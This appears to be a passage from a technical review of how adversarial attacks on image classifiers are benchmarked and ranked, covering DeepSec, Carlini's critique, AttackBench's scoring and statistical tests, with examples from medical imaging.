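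Sometimes a paper does not make clear what its success rate measures. Fime and colleagues report that strong PGD reduced their FedAvg model to 0% accuracy on TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, with a success rate of 72.78%. At zero accuracy, the success rate should be 100%, whether it covers all images or only those the model classified correctly before the attack. The paper does not define the rate, but it may be the share of all images whose predicted class changed. That share would include the 58.96% that the model classified correctly before the attack, plus some that it had already misclassified.

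A model can have the worst result on one metric and the best on another. In the targeted test by Ghamizi and colleagues, the RSNA-trained model did not rank the right finding first on any of the attacked images. Yet it was the most robust of the six models by mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the model's 18 outputs and their correct values.

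## What must be the same for every attack in a fair comparison?

A fair comparison must run every attack on the same images and models, but that isn't enough. In 2019 Ling and colleagues published DeepSec, a platform that provided 16 attacks and 13 defences through one interface, and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Carlini (2019) examined parts of the code and the results in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, and concluded that the results misrepresented both the attacks and the defences. He advised readers to disregard the main tables except as evidence on how well attacks transfer.

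### DeepSec and its critic

One fault in DeepSec was that it tested different attacks on different images. Ling and colleagues computed altered images on an undefended model, kept only those that fooled it, and tried these on the defended models. Two of the attacks came from Kurakin and colleagues. LLC takes a single step towards the class that the model rates least likely, and ILLC takes many. ILLC was much stronger in the original experiments, but in DeepSec, LLC had a higher success rate against a model hardened by adversarial training, at 39% to ILLC's 16.3%. However, LLC had fooled the undefended model on only 134 of 1,000 images, so its 39% is about 52 images. ILLC had fooled it on all 1,000, so its 16.3% is 163 images. DeepSec's table gives no result for the other 866 LLC images.

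DeepSec also averaged over threat models. Carlini points out that a robustness of 60% then describes an attacker who picks a norm at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time and ℓ0 5%), picks one of the attacks for that norm at random, and fails 60% of the time, which no attacker would do. On CIFAR-10 the average favoured a defence called NAT, although direct attacks had already shown it to be weaker in every norm than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Some of the budgets were also too large to be meaningful. With ε = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, and with 0.6 they can turn it into a faint copy of a different image, so the original label no longer applies.

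In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, posted on the project's GitHub page, Carlini (2019) objected that the attacks had never been run on the defended models. The code's owner replied that the paper had stated early on that it assumes an attacker who knows the target model fully but is unaware of any defence. The owner added that an attack designed for a particular defence depends on the attacker's skill and that nobody can prove it is the best possible attack. Users who wanted such tests, the owner said, could load a defended model into the platform themselves. Carlini answered that the paper should then limit its claims to transfer attacks throughout, since a conference speaker had already quoted it to argue that defences hold up in the white-box setting.

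The owner was right that no one can prove an attack optimal, but that doesn't answer the complaint. A white-box attacker computes gradients on the model actually in use, and an unmodified PGD could have done that. The project seems to have stopped there. The code's catalogue page on Ecosyste.ms, *DEEPSEC*, dates the last change to 21 May 2019 and lists 15 open issues. Researchers still kept using it. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack by Increasing the Network Capacity* (2022) bases its evaluation on DeepSec and calls it a "unique platform".

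### One threat model and one set of images

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for the attacks themselves. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. All but two of the classifiers have a defence, in most cases adversarial training. None of them is medical, so the scores are weak evidence about attacks on X-rays, but the procedure does not depend on what the images show.

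AttackBench ranks attacks separately for each norm and never averages across norms, because an attack built to keep changes small in one norm will usually look bad in another. The attacker's goal is also fixed, since all the attacks are untargeted. An attack may still aim at particular classes along the way. For example, the targeted version of APGD tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result, and it qualifies as an untargeted attack as long as the passes used on every class are counted.

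AttackBench runs every attack on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and the same 5,000 random ImageNet photographs. It computes a SHA-512 hash of each image, a long code that is in practice unique to that exact input, so that other teams can confirm they have the same images. Cinà and colleagues chose this over redistributing the images partly to avoid breaking licences, and hospital data usually come with stricter terms than photographs. Hashes would also expose some of the unit errors found in medical studies. If one team scales pixels from 0 to 1 and another from −1 to 1, or if they resize the X-rays differently, their hashes won't match. However, a harmless rounding difference also changes the hash.

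### Counting passes through the model

Giving every attack the same number of steps, as studies often do, is unfair because some attacks need more computation per step than others. A PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass. Some implementations of C&W and of FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, use two backward passes where one would do, because they calculate the gradients of two logits separately. Other attacks restart from several points or search for a good setting as they run. Cinà and colleagues therefore limit each attack to 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together. This allows 1,000 steps for an attack that uses one of each per step.

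To enforce the limit without editing anybody's attack, they enclose the model in a wrapper, a layer of software through which all traffic between attack and model passes. The procedure for each image is as follows:

1. The wrapper sets its counter to zero, and the program stores the image's hash.
2. The attack runs as its programmers wrote it, and every forward or backward pass adds one to the counter.
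3. Whenever a submitted image fools the model, the wrapper measures its distance from the original and keeps it if it is the closest so far.
4. Once the counter reaches 2,000, the wrapper answers every forward pass with the correct class and every backward pass with a gradient of zeros.
5. The program records the smallest distance found and the number of passes used.

Step 4 lets the attack keep running after an image reaches the limit, because stopping the attack early could crash it and because attacks usually process many images at once, some of which reach the limit before others. The attack then gets no gradient and no sign of success for that image, so it makes no further progress on it.

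Step 3 corrects a fault in what some programs return, which is separate from how well they search. In *Indicators of attack failure* (2022), which Cinà and colleagues cite, Pintor and others showed that some programs return the image from the last step even if an earlier one was better. An attack might fool a model at step 40 with a change of 0.02, then finish at step 100 with a change of 0.03 or with an image that the model reads correctly. AttackBench records 0.02. The score is a best case, so a hospital's engineer who runs the same library without the wrapper may get a worse result.

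The limit of 2,000 is high for medical research, where Fime and colleagues took 10 steps, Rodriguez and colleagues 20, and Ghamizi and colleagues 25 in their main tests. It fits Carlini's advice in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* to use at least 1,000 iterations, because he argues that no realistic attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. The limit is low for black-box attacks, though. Square Attack normally makes 5,000 queries in AutoAttack, so the wrapper would stop it less than halfway through. AttackBench avoids the problem by including only attacks that use gradients.

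Passes are a better measure of computation than time because they don't depend on the hardware, but they don't capture every difference in running time. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, Foolbox's BIM and AdvLib's PGD used almost exactly the same number of passes, yet BIM took about two and a half times as long (692 seconds versus 282). AttackBench reports both figures.

### Letting fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks compete

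Cinà and colleagues run fixed-budget attacks such as PGD repeatedly with different budgets to find the smallest change that works for each image. In ℓ∞, the search starts with a budget of 1/255. The budget doubles after a failure and halves after a success until the search has one budget that fails and one that works. The search then tries the midpoint and keeps halving the gap until it has made ten runs.

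Suppose that PGD can fool a model on a certain X-ray with any budget from 5.3/255 upwards. In units of 1/255, the search goes like this:

| Run | Budget tried | Result | Smallest working budget lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | 1 and above |
| 2 | 2 | fails | 2 and above |
| 3 | 4 | fails | 4 and above |
| 4 | 8 | works | 4 and 8 |
| 5 | 6 | works | 4 and 6 |
| 6 | 5 | fails | 5 and 6 |
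| 7 | 5.5 | works | 5 and 5.5 |
| 8 | 5.25 | fails | 5.25 and 5.5 |
| 9 | 5.375 | works | 5.25 and 5.375 |
| 10 | 5.3125 | works | 5.25 and 5.3125 |

The search ends with 5.3125/255, very close to the true value. For the other norms, it starts from a budget of 1 in ℓ2, 10 in ℓ1 and 100 in ℓ0, to suit the scale of each norm.

All ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so PGD gets about 200 passes, or 100 steps, at each budget. That is a tenth of what Carlini recommends for a single evaluation. A minimum-norm attack can spend all its passes on one continuous search, which should give it an advantage. The disadvantage for fixed-budget attacks can't be severe, because APGD, which is one of them, still ranked at or near the top in ℓ∞ on both data sets. It could matter more on a model that PGD needs several hundred steps to break, which could be tested in a medical benchmark by repeating a few runs with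 a higher pass limit.

### Tuning, restarts and chance

An attack's inventors usually know which settings suit it and rarely tune rival attacks as carefully. AttackBench runs every attack with the default settings of its code. The main exception is C&W, which in most libraries defaults to 10,000 steps for each of several values of the constant c. Cinà and colleagues shortened the whole search to fit into 2,000 passes.

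Using default settings is fair in that no attack gets special treatment, but the programmers chose those defaults for ordinary photographs. If they suit greyscale X-rays badly, the ranking will partly reflect which attacks' defaults happened to work on X-rays. Alternatively, each team could tune its attack on a separate set of images, with the same limit on passes for everyone, and then freeze the settings before the test. This takes more work but would come closer to what a determined attacker does.

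A fair comparison also needs a rule for restarts. In AttackBench, an attack may restart as often as its code specifies, but the passes from all its starts count toward the same limit of 2,000. The strongest test that Mądry and colleagues ran on handwritten digits, with 100 steps and 20 starts, would take about 4,000 passes at a single budget. An attack doesn't have to use all 2,000 passes. FGSM takes only one step per budget, so its whole search over budgets used 60.

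Attacks with random starts give slightly different results each time, so a benchmark should repeat them and report the spread. DeepSec did not report it. When Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If another attack varied as much, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, and a ten-point lead could easily be luck. FGSM as Goodfellow and colleagues defined it has no randomness, so a spread this large is a reason to check the code.

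### Checking the code

Four of DeepSec's attacks fell well short of the results that Carlini compared them with on handwritten digits:

| Attack | Success in DeepSec | Success elsewhere | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own code, on DeepSec's model |
| JSMA, an ℓ0 attack | 76% | 95% | CleverHans, a public attack library |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier paper |
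| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier paper |

The FGSM row is the strongest evidence, because the model is the same and only the code differs. The gaps for BIM and PGD could in principle come from a different model, though an 18% failure rate for PGD at such a large budget is suspicious on any undefended network. He also faulted DeepSec's adversarial training for mixing in clean images, using too small a network and stopping after 20 rounds instead of 83.

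An unfinished draft of the critique describes how Carlini tested FGSM, and a medical benchmark could copy the method. DeepSec and CleverHans used different programming frameworks, so he first copied the trained weights from one to the other and confirmed that both versions of the model gave the same answer with the same confidence on every image. He then ran CleverHans's FGSM on the copy, which misread 61% of the attacked images. Finally, he fed those images back into the original model, which also misread 61%, so the copy was not merely easier to fool.

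AttackBench shows that such faults are common in the public libraries on which medical researchers rely. Cinà and colleagues took attacks from six of these libraries and, where possible, from the inventors' own code. The next table gives their results for C&W in ℓ2 on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with no cap on the size of the change:

| Library | Images fooled | Forward passes | Backward passes |
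|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | 100% | 771 | 771 |
| AdvLib | 99.9% | 801 | 799 |
| CleverHans | 99.2% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| TorchAttacks | 72.9% | 553 | 553 |
| ART | 61.2% | 476 | 1,523 |

If C&W came from ART and a rival attack came from Foolbox, the results would largely reflect differences between the two libraries. ART makes about three backward passes for every forward pass, so it completes fewer steps on the same budget.

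APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, varied even more. AttackBench scores each attack by its optimality, a measure of how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks combined. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its inventors' code and about 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of random starts, which is one in the original and five in ART. If one start takes 200 passes at each budget, five can take 1,000, and the attack reaches the limit on passes after two of the ten budgets, before it has tested smaller changes. Extra starts would make APGD more thorough at a single ε, but they greatly lowered its score under a fixed limit.

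Restarts may not explain the whole gap. The paper's tables label the 90.9% entry "APGD-ℓ1", a variant designed for that norm, and label ART's entry plain APGD. AdvLib's plain APGD entry averages about 81% on the five CIFAR-10 models. That is below the original's 90.9% but still far above ART's score, so most of the gap does seem to come from ART's code or settings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, credits the 90.9% to AdvLib, which the detailed tables don't support. It also describes a continuously updated online leaderboard, so the 2024 scores may no longer be current.

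On ImageNet, APGD's original code did much worse than the AdvLib version, scoring 39.1% against 97% in ℓ∞ and 36.2% against 95.9% in ℓ2. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss, but they don't report a run in which only the loss changed. The original code scored 97.5% in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, so cross-entropy can't be a bad choice everywhere. The DLR loss doesn't work for two-class medical models, so a benchmark that includes them would have to specify a replacement for AdvLib's default.

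Other faults stop an attack from running at all. Foolbox's version of FMN, a minimum-norm attack, crashes in ℓ0, and TorchAttacks' DeepFool crashes on certain labels. Crashes are hard to miss, so they are less dangerous than faults that weaken an attack unnoticed. For example, FAB in ℓ1 fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 model on 94% of images in the original code but on 5% in TorchAttacks, although both versions made 311 forward and 1,544 backward passes. A user who saw only the TorchAttacks figure might think the model was nearly immune. Ecosyste.ms lists an open bug report about something missing from the ℓ1 part of TorchAttacks' FAB, which is quite possibly the same fault.

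### Two sanity checks

Some failures can be found in the results without reading the code. For example, robust accuracy must never rise as the budget grows, because Carlini notes that an adversary with strictly more power "should never do worse". DeepSec failed this check on handwritten digits, where the attacker succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. In the draft, Carlini attributes a similar anomaly to FGSM, whose single step can overshoot the region where the model makes mistakes.

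The chest X-ray study by Ghamizi and colleagues fails it too, with top-1 robust accuracy rising from 3.84% at a budget of 0.5/255 to 8.06% at 4/255. If both runs used the same model and images, the correct figure at the larger budget is at most 3.84%, because every error found at the smaller budget still counts, and the published figure is more than twice the correct one. The researchers suspected that the attack used too few steps, but they haven't confirmed this because they varied the number of steps only at the smallest budget.

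Another of their measurements suggests a different cause. Top-3 robust accuracy, which measures the overlap between the model's three highest-scoring findings and the three correct ones, fell from 34.56% to 13% over the same range, so PGD did use the larger budget. It may have been raising a loss that covers all 18 findings, which could push several correct findings down the list without always displacing the one at the top. More steps wouldn't fix that, but a loss aimed at the top finding might.

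AttackBench's results always pass this check. It records the smallest successful change for each image, and the share of images whose smallest change is at most ε can't fall as ε grows. This removes any drops from the curve, but those drops could have warned of a problem, so the other check matters more.

Robust accuracy must reach zero when an attack's budget is unlimited. Cinà and colleagues take this check from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini and others. With no limit, an attacker can replace a picture of a healthy lung with one of a diseased lung, so an attack that still fails is faulty. A smaller budget of ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞ is also a useful test, because it allows an attack to turn every image into the same grey rectangle. The model has to give them all the same answer, so a working attack should leave the model's accuracy no higher than the share of images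 in one class.

In AttackBench, many implementations fail even at unlimited ε, including ART's C&W, with 61.2% in the table above. TorchAttacks' APGD in ℓ2 fooled the same model on only 7.6% of images, with one forward pass and no backward passes recorded. The attack evidently never started, and the 7.6% must be images that the model already misclassified. Yet in ℓ∞, the same library's APGD was among the best attacks in the benchmark when Cinà and colleagues gave it one image at a time. The problem may therefore be in how the benchmark and the library handle batches of images, rather than in the APGD code itself.

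An attack can pass this check and still be weak. ART's APGD in ℓ1 eventually fooled the CIFAR-10 models on nearly every image, but with changes much larger than necessary, so it scored only 26%.

### What the comparison would cost

The number of passes, and with it most of the cost, is easy to calculate in advance. With 1,000 medical images, 2,000 passes per image, 8 models and 20 attacks, the maximum is

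1,000 × 2,000 × 8 × 20 = 320,000,000 passes

for one threat model. If a graphics processor handles 1,000 image passes per second, that is 320,000 seconds, or 3.7 days. Larger images and networks would slow it down, and each additional norm adds about as much again. Attacks that stop early, like FGSM, bring the total below the maximum.

AttackBench was much larger. Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, but the runs they list add up to 650, with 510 on CIFAR-10 (10,000 images each) and 140 on ImageNet (5,000 images each). At 2,000 passes per image, the listed runs could use up to 11.6 billion passes, about 36 times the medical figure.

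Much of that went on testing the same attack in several libraries. A medical benchmark that tested five versions of each attack would need up to 1.6 billion passes. It could avoid most of these by first trying every version on one model and a few dozen images, then dropping those that fail at unlimited ε. Cinà and colleagues similarly took only 35 of the 102 implementations from their first data set on to their second, ImageNet. Adding an attack later takes little compute, because the stored distances of the earlier attacks remain valid. A new attack needs at most 16 million passes, which would take about four and a half hours at the same speed.

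## How is attack strength scored and turned into a ranking?

Once every attack has run on every image within the same limit on passes, the benchmark holds one number for each attack and image: the smallest change with which that attack fooled the model. A score condenses an attack's list of changes into one figure, and different scores can put the same attacks in different orders. An invented example with four images shows how this happens. The model classifies all four correctly before the attack, and the smallest successful changes, in units of 1/255, are:

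| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Attack B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

### Success at one budget

Most papers on fixed-budget attacks report the success rate at a single ε. Cinà and colleagues define it as

ASR(ε) = (number of images with d ≤ ε) / (number of all images)

where d is the smallest successful change for an image. An image that the model misreads before the attack has d = 0, so this version of the success rate includes the model's own errors.

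At ε = 1, A succeeds on 50% of the images and B on none. At ε = 2, A still succeeds on 50%, but B succeeds on 75%. A would therefore rank higher if only ε = 1 were tested, and B would rank higher if only ε = 2 were tested. At ε = 6, both succeed on every image, so a test at that budget couldn't separate them.

Robust accuracy at any ε is 100% minus this success rate, so reporting it as well adds no information, and a ranking that combined the two would count the same evidence twice. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* mentions an analysis of 138 biomedical competitions that found this kind of mistake in three, where the organisers had unknowingly ranked entrants on two versions of one metric.

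### The median and the mean

For minimum-norm attacks, researchers usually report the median or mean of the smallest changes. The median is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the images. It is 2 for B and 3.5 for A (by convention, the midpoint of the two middle values), so B looks stronger by this measure. However, the median can hide very poor results on almost half of the images. For example, B's median would still be 2 if its fourth image needed a change of 500 instead of 5.

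The mean includes every image, but an attack that fails on an image leaves no change to average. Some researchers might then average over the successes only, so that failing can improve an attack's score. Suppose that A failed on images 3 and 4 instead of returning changes of 6. Its mean would improve from 3.5 to 1, although the attack had become worse.

### The curve and the area under it

The security evaluation curve plots robust accuracy, 1 − ASR(ε), against the budget. It starts at the model's clean accuracy and falls as ε grows, and a stronger attack makes it fall sooner. (In the conference version of their paper, Cinà and colleagues call it the robustness evaluation curve.) The area under it up to some budget ε₀ summarises the attack's effect over the whole range:

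AUSEC(ε₀) = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀

where ρ(ε) is robust accuracy at budget ε. A smaller area means a stronger attack.

Each image counts as correct from zero up to the smallest change that fools the model, so this area equals the average of those smallest changes, with ε₀ used for any larger value and for any failure. Up to ε₀ = 5, A has an area of (1 + 1 + 5 + 5)/4 = 3 and B has an area of (2 + 2 + 2 + 5)/4 = 2.75. Skipping difficult images doesn't improve an attack's score, because each failure counts as ε₀, the largest possible value.

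Areas from different models can't be compared directly. A model with a clean accuracy of 60% starts lower on the graph than one with 95%, so it tends to have a smaller area even if the attack is no better. A model that resists small changes has a larger area whichever attack is used. Averaging raw areas over several models would therefore give the most robust models the most influence.

### Local and global optimality

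AttackBench deals with this by comparing each attack with the best result that any attack achieved on the same model. Cinà and colleagues construct a combined best attack by taking, for every image, the smallest change that any tested attack found. In the example these changes are 1, 1, 2 and 5. They then set ε₀ to the smallest budget at which the combined attack leaves no image correctly classified, which here is 5. The score, called local optimality, is

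ξ = (ρ · ε₀ − AUSEC of the attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − AUSEC of the combined best attack)

where ρ is clean accuracy. The product ρ · ε₀ is the area that remains under an attack that achieves nothing. The numerator is thus the area that the attack removes, and the denominator is the area that the best known results remove. An attack that matches the best change on every image scores 1, and one that causes no new errors below ε₀ scores 0.

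The combined attack in the example has an area of (1 + 1 + 2 + 5)/4 = 2.25. Attack A scores (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.25) = 0.73 and attack B scores (5 − 2.75)/(5 − 2.25) = 0.82, so B ranks first.

Global optimality is the plain average of an attack's local scores over all M models in the model zoo:

ξ(global) = (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_M) / M

AttackBench ranks attacks by this average. Its project page describes the best attack as one that also needs fewer queries and less time, but the ranking score includes neither. An attack that uses all 2,000 passes scores the same as one that finds the same changes in 200.

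"Optimal" means best among the attacks tested. In a benchmark that contained only weak attacks, one of them would score close to 1, so an attack that scores 0.95 in one benchmark may be much weaker than an attack that scores 0.95 in another. With more than 100 implementations, AttackBench has a better reference than most medical comparisons could build, but nobody knows how far the combined result is from the true minimum.

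A less obvious weakness is that the most resistant image alone determines ε₀. Suppose the best known change is 2 on 999 images and 4 on the last one, and an attack needs twice the best change on every image. Since ε₀ is 4, the attack scores 0. If the best known change on the last image is instead 40, ε₀ rises to 40 and the attack scores 0.95, although it still needs twice the best change on every image. Cinà and colleagues intend the penalty to be milder on more robust models, but here it is milder because of one unusual image out of a thousand.

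### AttackBench's ranking

On the five CIFAR-10 models, the highest global scores, as percentages, were:

| Place | ℓ∞ attack | Score | ℓ2 attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Targeted APGD | 97.6 | DDN | 92.9 |
| 2 | APGD | 97.5 | APGD | 92.9 |
| 3 | BIM | 94.6 | Targeted APGD | 92.2 |
| 4 | PGD | 93.2 | PDGD | 91.7 |
| 5 | PDPGD | 90.8 | FMN | 90.8 |

PGD's score is the average of its five local scores. DDN, PDGD, PDPGD and FMN are minimum-norm attacks. DDN, for example, adjusts the size of the change separately from its direction. On ImageNet, targeted APGD again came first in ℓ∞ and DDN in ℓ2. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that the step length doesn't depend on the gradient's original size, and Cinà and colleagues report that none of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size.

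FGSM, which appears often in the medical literature, ranked near the bottom, scoring 62.9 in ℓ∞ and 37.9 in its ℓ2 version. With no cap on the size of the change, it fooled the models on 97.6% of the images in both norms, so it ranked low because it needed much larger changes than other attacks. PGD beat it in ℓ∞ on all five models by 10 to 41 points, so the order of these two is among the most secure in the table.

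The low scores are harder to interpret than the high ones. TorchAttacks' version of APGD, which evidently never started in the main runs, should have scored 0 by the formula. In the published tables it scores between 56 and 71 on every model, averaging 61 in ℓ∞, almost the same as FGSM, and 63 in ℓ2, far above FGSM. The calculation evidently departs from the formula for some attacks that fail on most images. FGSM eventually succeeded on nearly all images, so its score is probably sound. Still, readers should check the success rate at unlimited ε before trusting any optimality score.

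An average over models can also hide where an attack breaks down. These are the local scores of four ℓ∞ attacks, with AdvLib's version of FAB:

| CIFAR-10 model | Targeted APGD | APGD | BIM | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Certified defence | 97.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 96.6 |
| Adversarial training against unseen attacks | 96.2 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 94.7 | 93.2 | 83.5 | 0.6 |
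| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 99.8 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.4 |

FAB's average of 78.3 doesn't reflect its performance on any of the five models. On the model that obscures its gradients, FAB fooled the model on 99.9% of images at unlimited ε, but it needed such large changes that its score was close to zero. Without that model, FAB's average would be 97.8, slightly ahead of BIM, and APGD would overtake targeted APGD for first place. Because the ranking depends on whether the model zoo includes this one defence, a medical benchmark should print the local score for each model next to the average.

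### How a new attack can reverse the order of two old ones

Suppose that someone adds an attack C to the four-image example, with smallest changes of 3, 3, 3 and 2. C sets a new record on image 4, where the previous best was 5. The combined best attack now needs 1, 1, 2 and 2, so ε₀ drops from 5 to 2. Up to that budget, A has an area of 1.5, the same as the combined attack, while B and C each have an area of 2, which is the whole box. The scores become:

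| | Before C | After C |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.73 | 1 |
| Attack B | 0.82 | 0 |
| Attack C | – | 0 |

A now ranks above B, although nobody has changed or rerun either attack. C holds the record on image 4 but scores 0 because it succeeds there only at the very edge of the range.

AttackBench recalculates all scores whenever an attack is added, so a new entry can change an existing attack's score and sometimes its rank. In a real benchmark with thousands of images, a reversal as extreme as this one is unlikely, but attacks with close scores can swap places much more easily. The two leading ℓ∞ attacks are only 0.1 points apart. A paper that quotes a leaderboard should give its date or version.

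If the organisers fix the range of ε in advance, the reversal cannot happen on any single model. With a range from 0 to 6, A removes 2.5 from the box and B removes 3.25, whatever other attacks exist. Before C is added, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.87. Afterwards, A scores 0.56, and B and C both score 0.72. When the combined result improves, all existing scores fall by the same factor, so B stays ahead of A.

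The organisers still have to choose the range well. In this example, A leads if the range ends below 4, B leads if it ends above 4, and they tie if it ends at exactly 4. The organisers should base the range on the size of change that matters for the images in question, and publish it before they see any results so that they can't use it to pick the winner.

Even with a fixed range, a new attack can reverse the order of two existing attacks when scores are averaged over several models. Suppose A scores 0.90 on one model and 0.60 on another, while B scores 0.80 and 0.68. A leads on average by 0.75 to 0.74. If a new attack improves the best known result on the first model enough to lower all existing scores there by a quarter, A drops to 0.675 and B to 0.60 on that model. B then leads on average by 0.640 to 0.638. To avoid this, a benchmark could update the combined best result only when a new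 edition appears. It could also divide by ρ · ε₀ alone, which no new attack can alter once the range is fixed, but the score would then no longer show how close an attack comes to the best known result.

### When curves cross

With all three attacks, the success rates at different budgets are:

| ε | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
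| 5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Attack A is strongest at a budget of 1, B at 2 and C at 3. One attack is clearly stronger than another only if its success rate is at least as high at every budget and higher at some. When two attacks' curves cross, neither is clearly stronger, and their ranking by any single score depends on how that score weights the budgets. The success rate at one ε counts only that budget, while the area under the curve weights every budget in the range equally. A is the best choice for an attacker who must stay below a change of 1, even if a ranking by area puts it last.

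The order of two attacks can also reverse from one model to another. DDN and APGD have the same global score in ℓ2, 92.9, but DDN leads by 88.7 to 81.1 on the model with the certified defence, while APGD leads by 92.8 to 83.2 on the model that obscures its gradients. Someone testing a particular hospital's classifier would learn more from the scores on the most similar model than from the tied global scores.

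Running several attacks, as AutoAttack does, may be best for someone who only wants to find as many errors as possible. No attack in AttackBench reached a global score of 100%, which Cinà and colleagues take as a reason to combine attacks when testing a model.

### How much of a difference is chance?

The images in a benchmark are a sample, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. For a success rate p on n images, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 images and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 53%.

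Suppose now that one attack succeeds on 1.6 points more of these images than another. If each attack had its own separate sample, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and a gap of 1.6 would be easy to explain by luck. But both attacks ran on the same images, and a test that uses this can detect much smaller differences. Say that A alone succeeds on 28 images, B alone succeeds on 12, and on the other 960 both succeed or both fail. Those 960 tell us nothing about which attack is stronger. If the two were equally strong, each of the remaining 40 would be as likely to go to A as to B, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

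(28 − 12)² / (28 + 12) = 256/40 = 6.4

Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the difference is significant in the paired test but not in the unpaired one. The paired standard error of the gap is only about 0.6 points.

McNemar's test suits yes-or-no results at one budget. For comparing the smallest changes themselves, *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) offers a paired method, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the per-image differences between two methods by size and checks whether those in favour of one method outweigh the rest. Wiesenfarth and colleagues prefer it to tests based on each method's average rank, because critics have pointed out that adding or removing a third method can change the result of such a test for the other two. AttackBench's scores for two attacks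 can also compare differently when a third is added or removed.

A benchmark with 20 attacks has 190 pairs to compare. If all the attacks were equally strong, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce nine or ten false differences on average. Holm's procedure corrects for this by ordering the pairs from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large by chance). It compares the first p-value with 0.05/190, the second with 0.05/189 and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. The split of 28 to 12 has a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02, which is convincing for a single planned comparison but well above the first limit of 0.00026. With 40 images on which the attacks disagree, the split would have to be at least 32 to 8 to meet that limit. An organiser who cares most about a few pairs, such as PGD against APGD, can name them in advance and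 correct only for those.

### Rankings in medical competitions

Organisers of biomedical image analysis competitions have faced these problems for years. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues examined 150 competitions up to the end of 2016, with 549 tasks, in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018). To measure how stable the rankings were, they asked the organisers of all 14 segmentation competitions of 2015 for each program's results on each test case. Thirteen provided them, and 56 tasks met the conditions for the analysis, such as having at least three competing programs.

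The researchers then ranked the programs again on 1,000 bootstrap samples per task, which are random selections from the test cases in which some appear more than once and others not at all. When they ranked by the Dice coefficient, the usual measure of overlap between a program's outline and the correct one, the original winner kept first place in only 21% of the tasks. The figure was 11% for the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between two outlines, and 9% for a variant that ignores the most extreme 5% of gaps. These figures probably count only winners that came first in all 1,000 samples, a strict standard under which a program that won 995 times would be considered unstable. In one task, even leaving out single test cases put 67% of the losing teams in first place at some point.

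Changes to the scoring also altered the order. In one task, the program ranked last of ten by the ordinary Hausdorff distance came first by the variant. Replacing the mean over test cases with the median sometimes changed almost every team's rank. Across the tasks, rankings were more stable when the researchers used the mean instead of the median, and when they averaged each program's scores before ranking instead of ranking the programs on every case and averaging the ranks. This supports using an area, which is a mean, over a median in an attack benchmark, although Maier-Hein and colleagues tested outlines, not attacks.

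They also found that scoring could reward failure, as it did with attack A above. Many organisers left missing results out of their averages. Of 419 programs that had not won, 25% would have come first if their teams had withheld the poorest outlines, which they could probably have spotted by eye. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have won this way. An attack benchmark that averages only over successful attacks would have the same loophole.

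The sampling problem should be much smaller in a benchmark of attacks, which can use more images. Half of the competition tasks had 20 test cases or fewer. With 20 images, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, seven times the error with 1,000. But more images don't help with the choice of metric or averaging method. An organiser can only publish these choices beforehand and show the results under reasonable alternatives. Few of the competitions did anything similar. Reports covered statistical tests for only 6% of the tasks and the handling of uncertainty for 7%.

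### Bootstrapping the ranks

Wiesenfarth and colleagues turned the bootstrap into a tool that any organiser can use, a free software package called challengeR. For an attack benchmark with 1,000 images, the procedure would be:

1. Draw 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 available, putting each one back after drawing it. On average, such a sample contains about 63% of the different images.
2. Calculate the score of every attack on this sample, keeping each image's results for all attacks together, and rank the attacks.
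3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. For each attack, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks.

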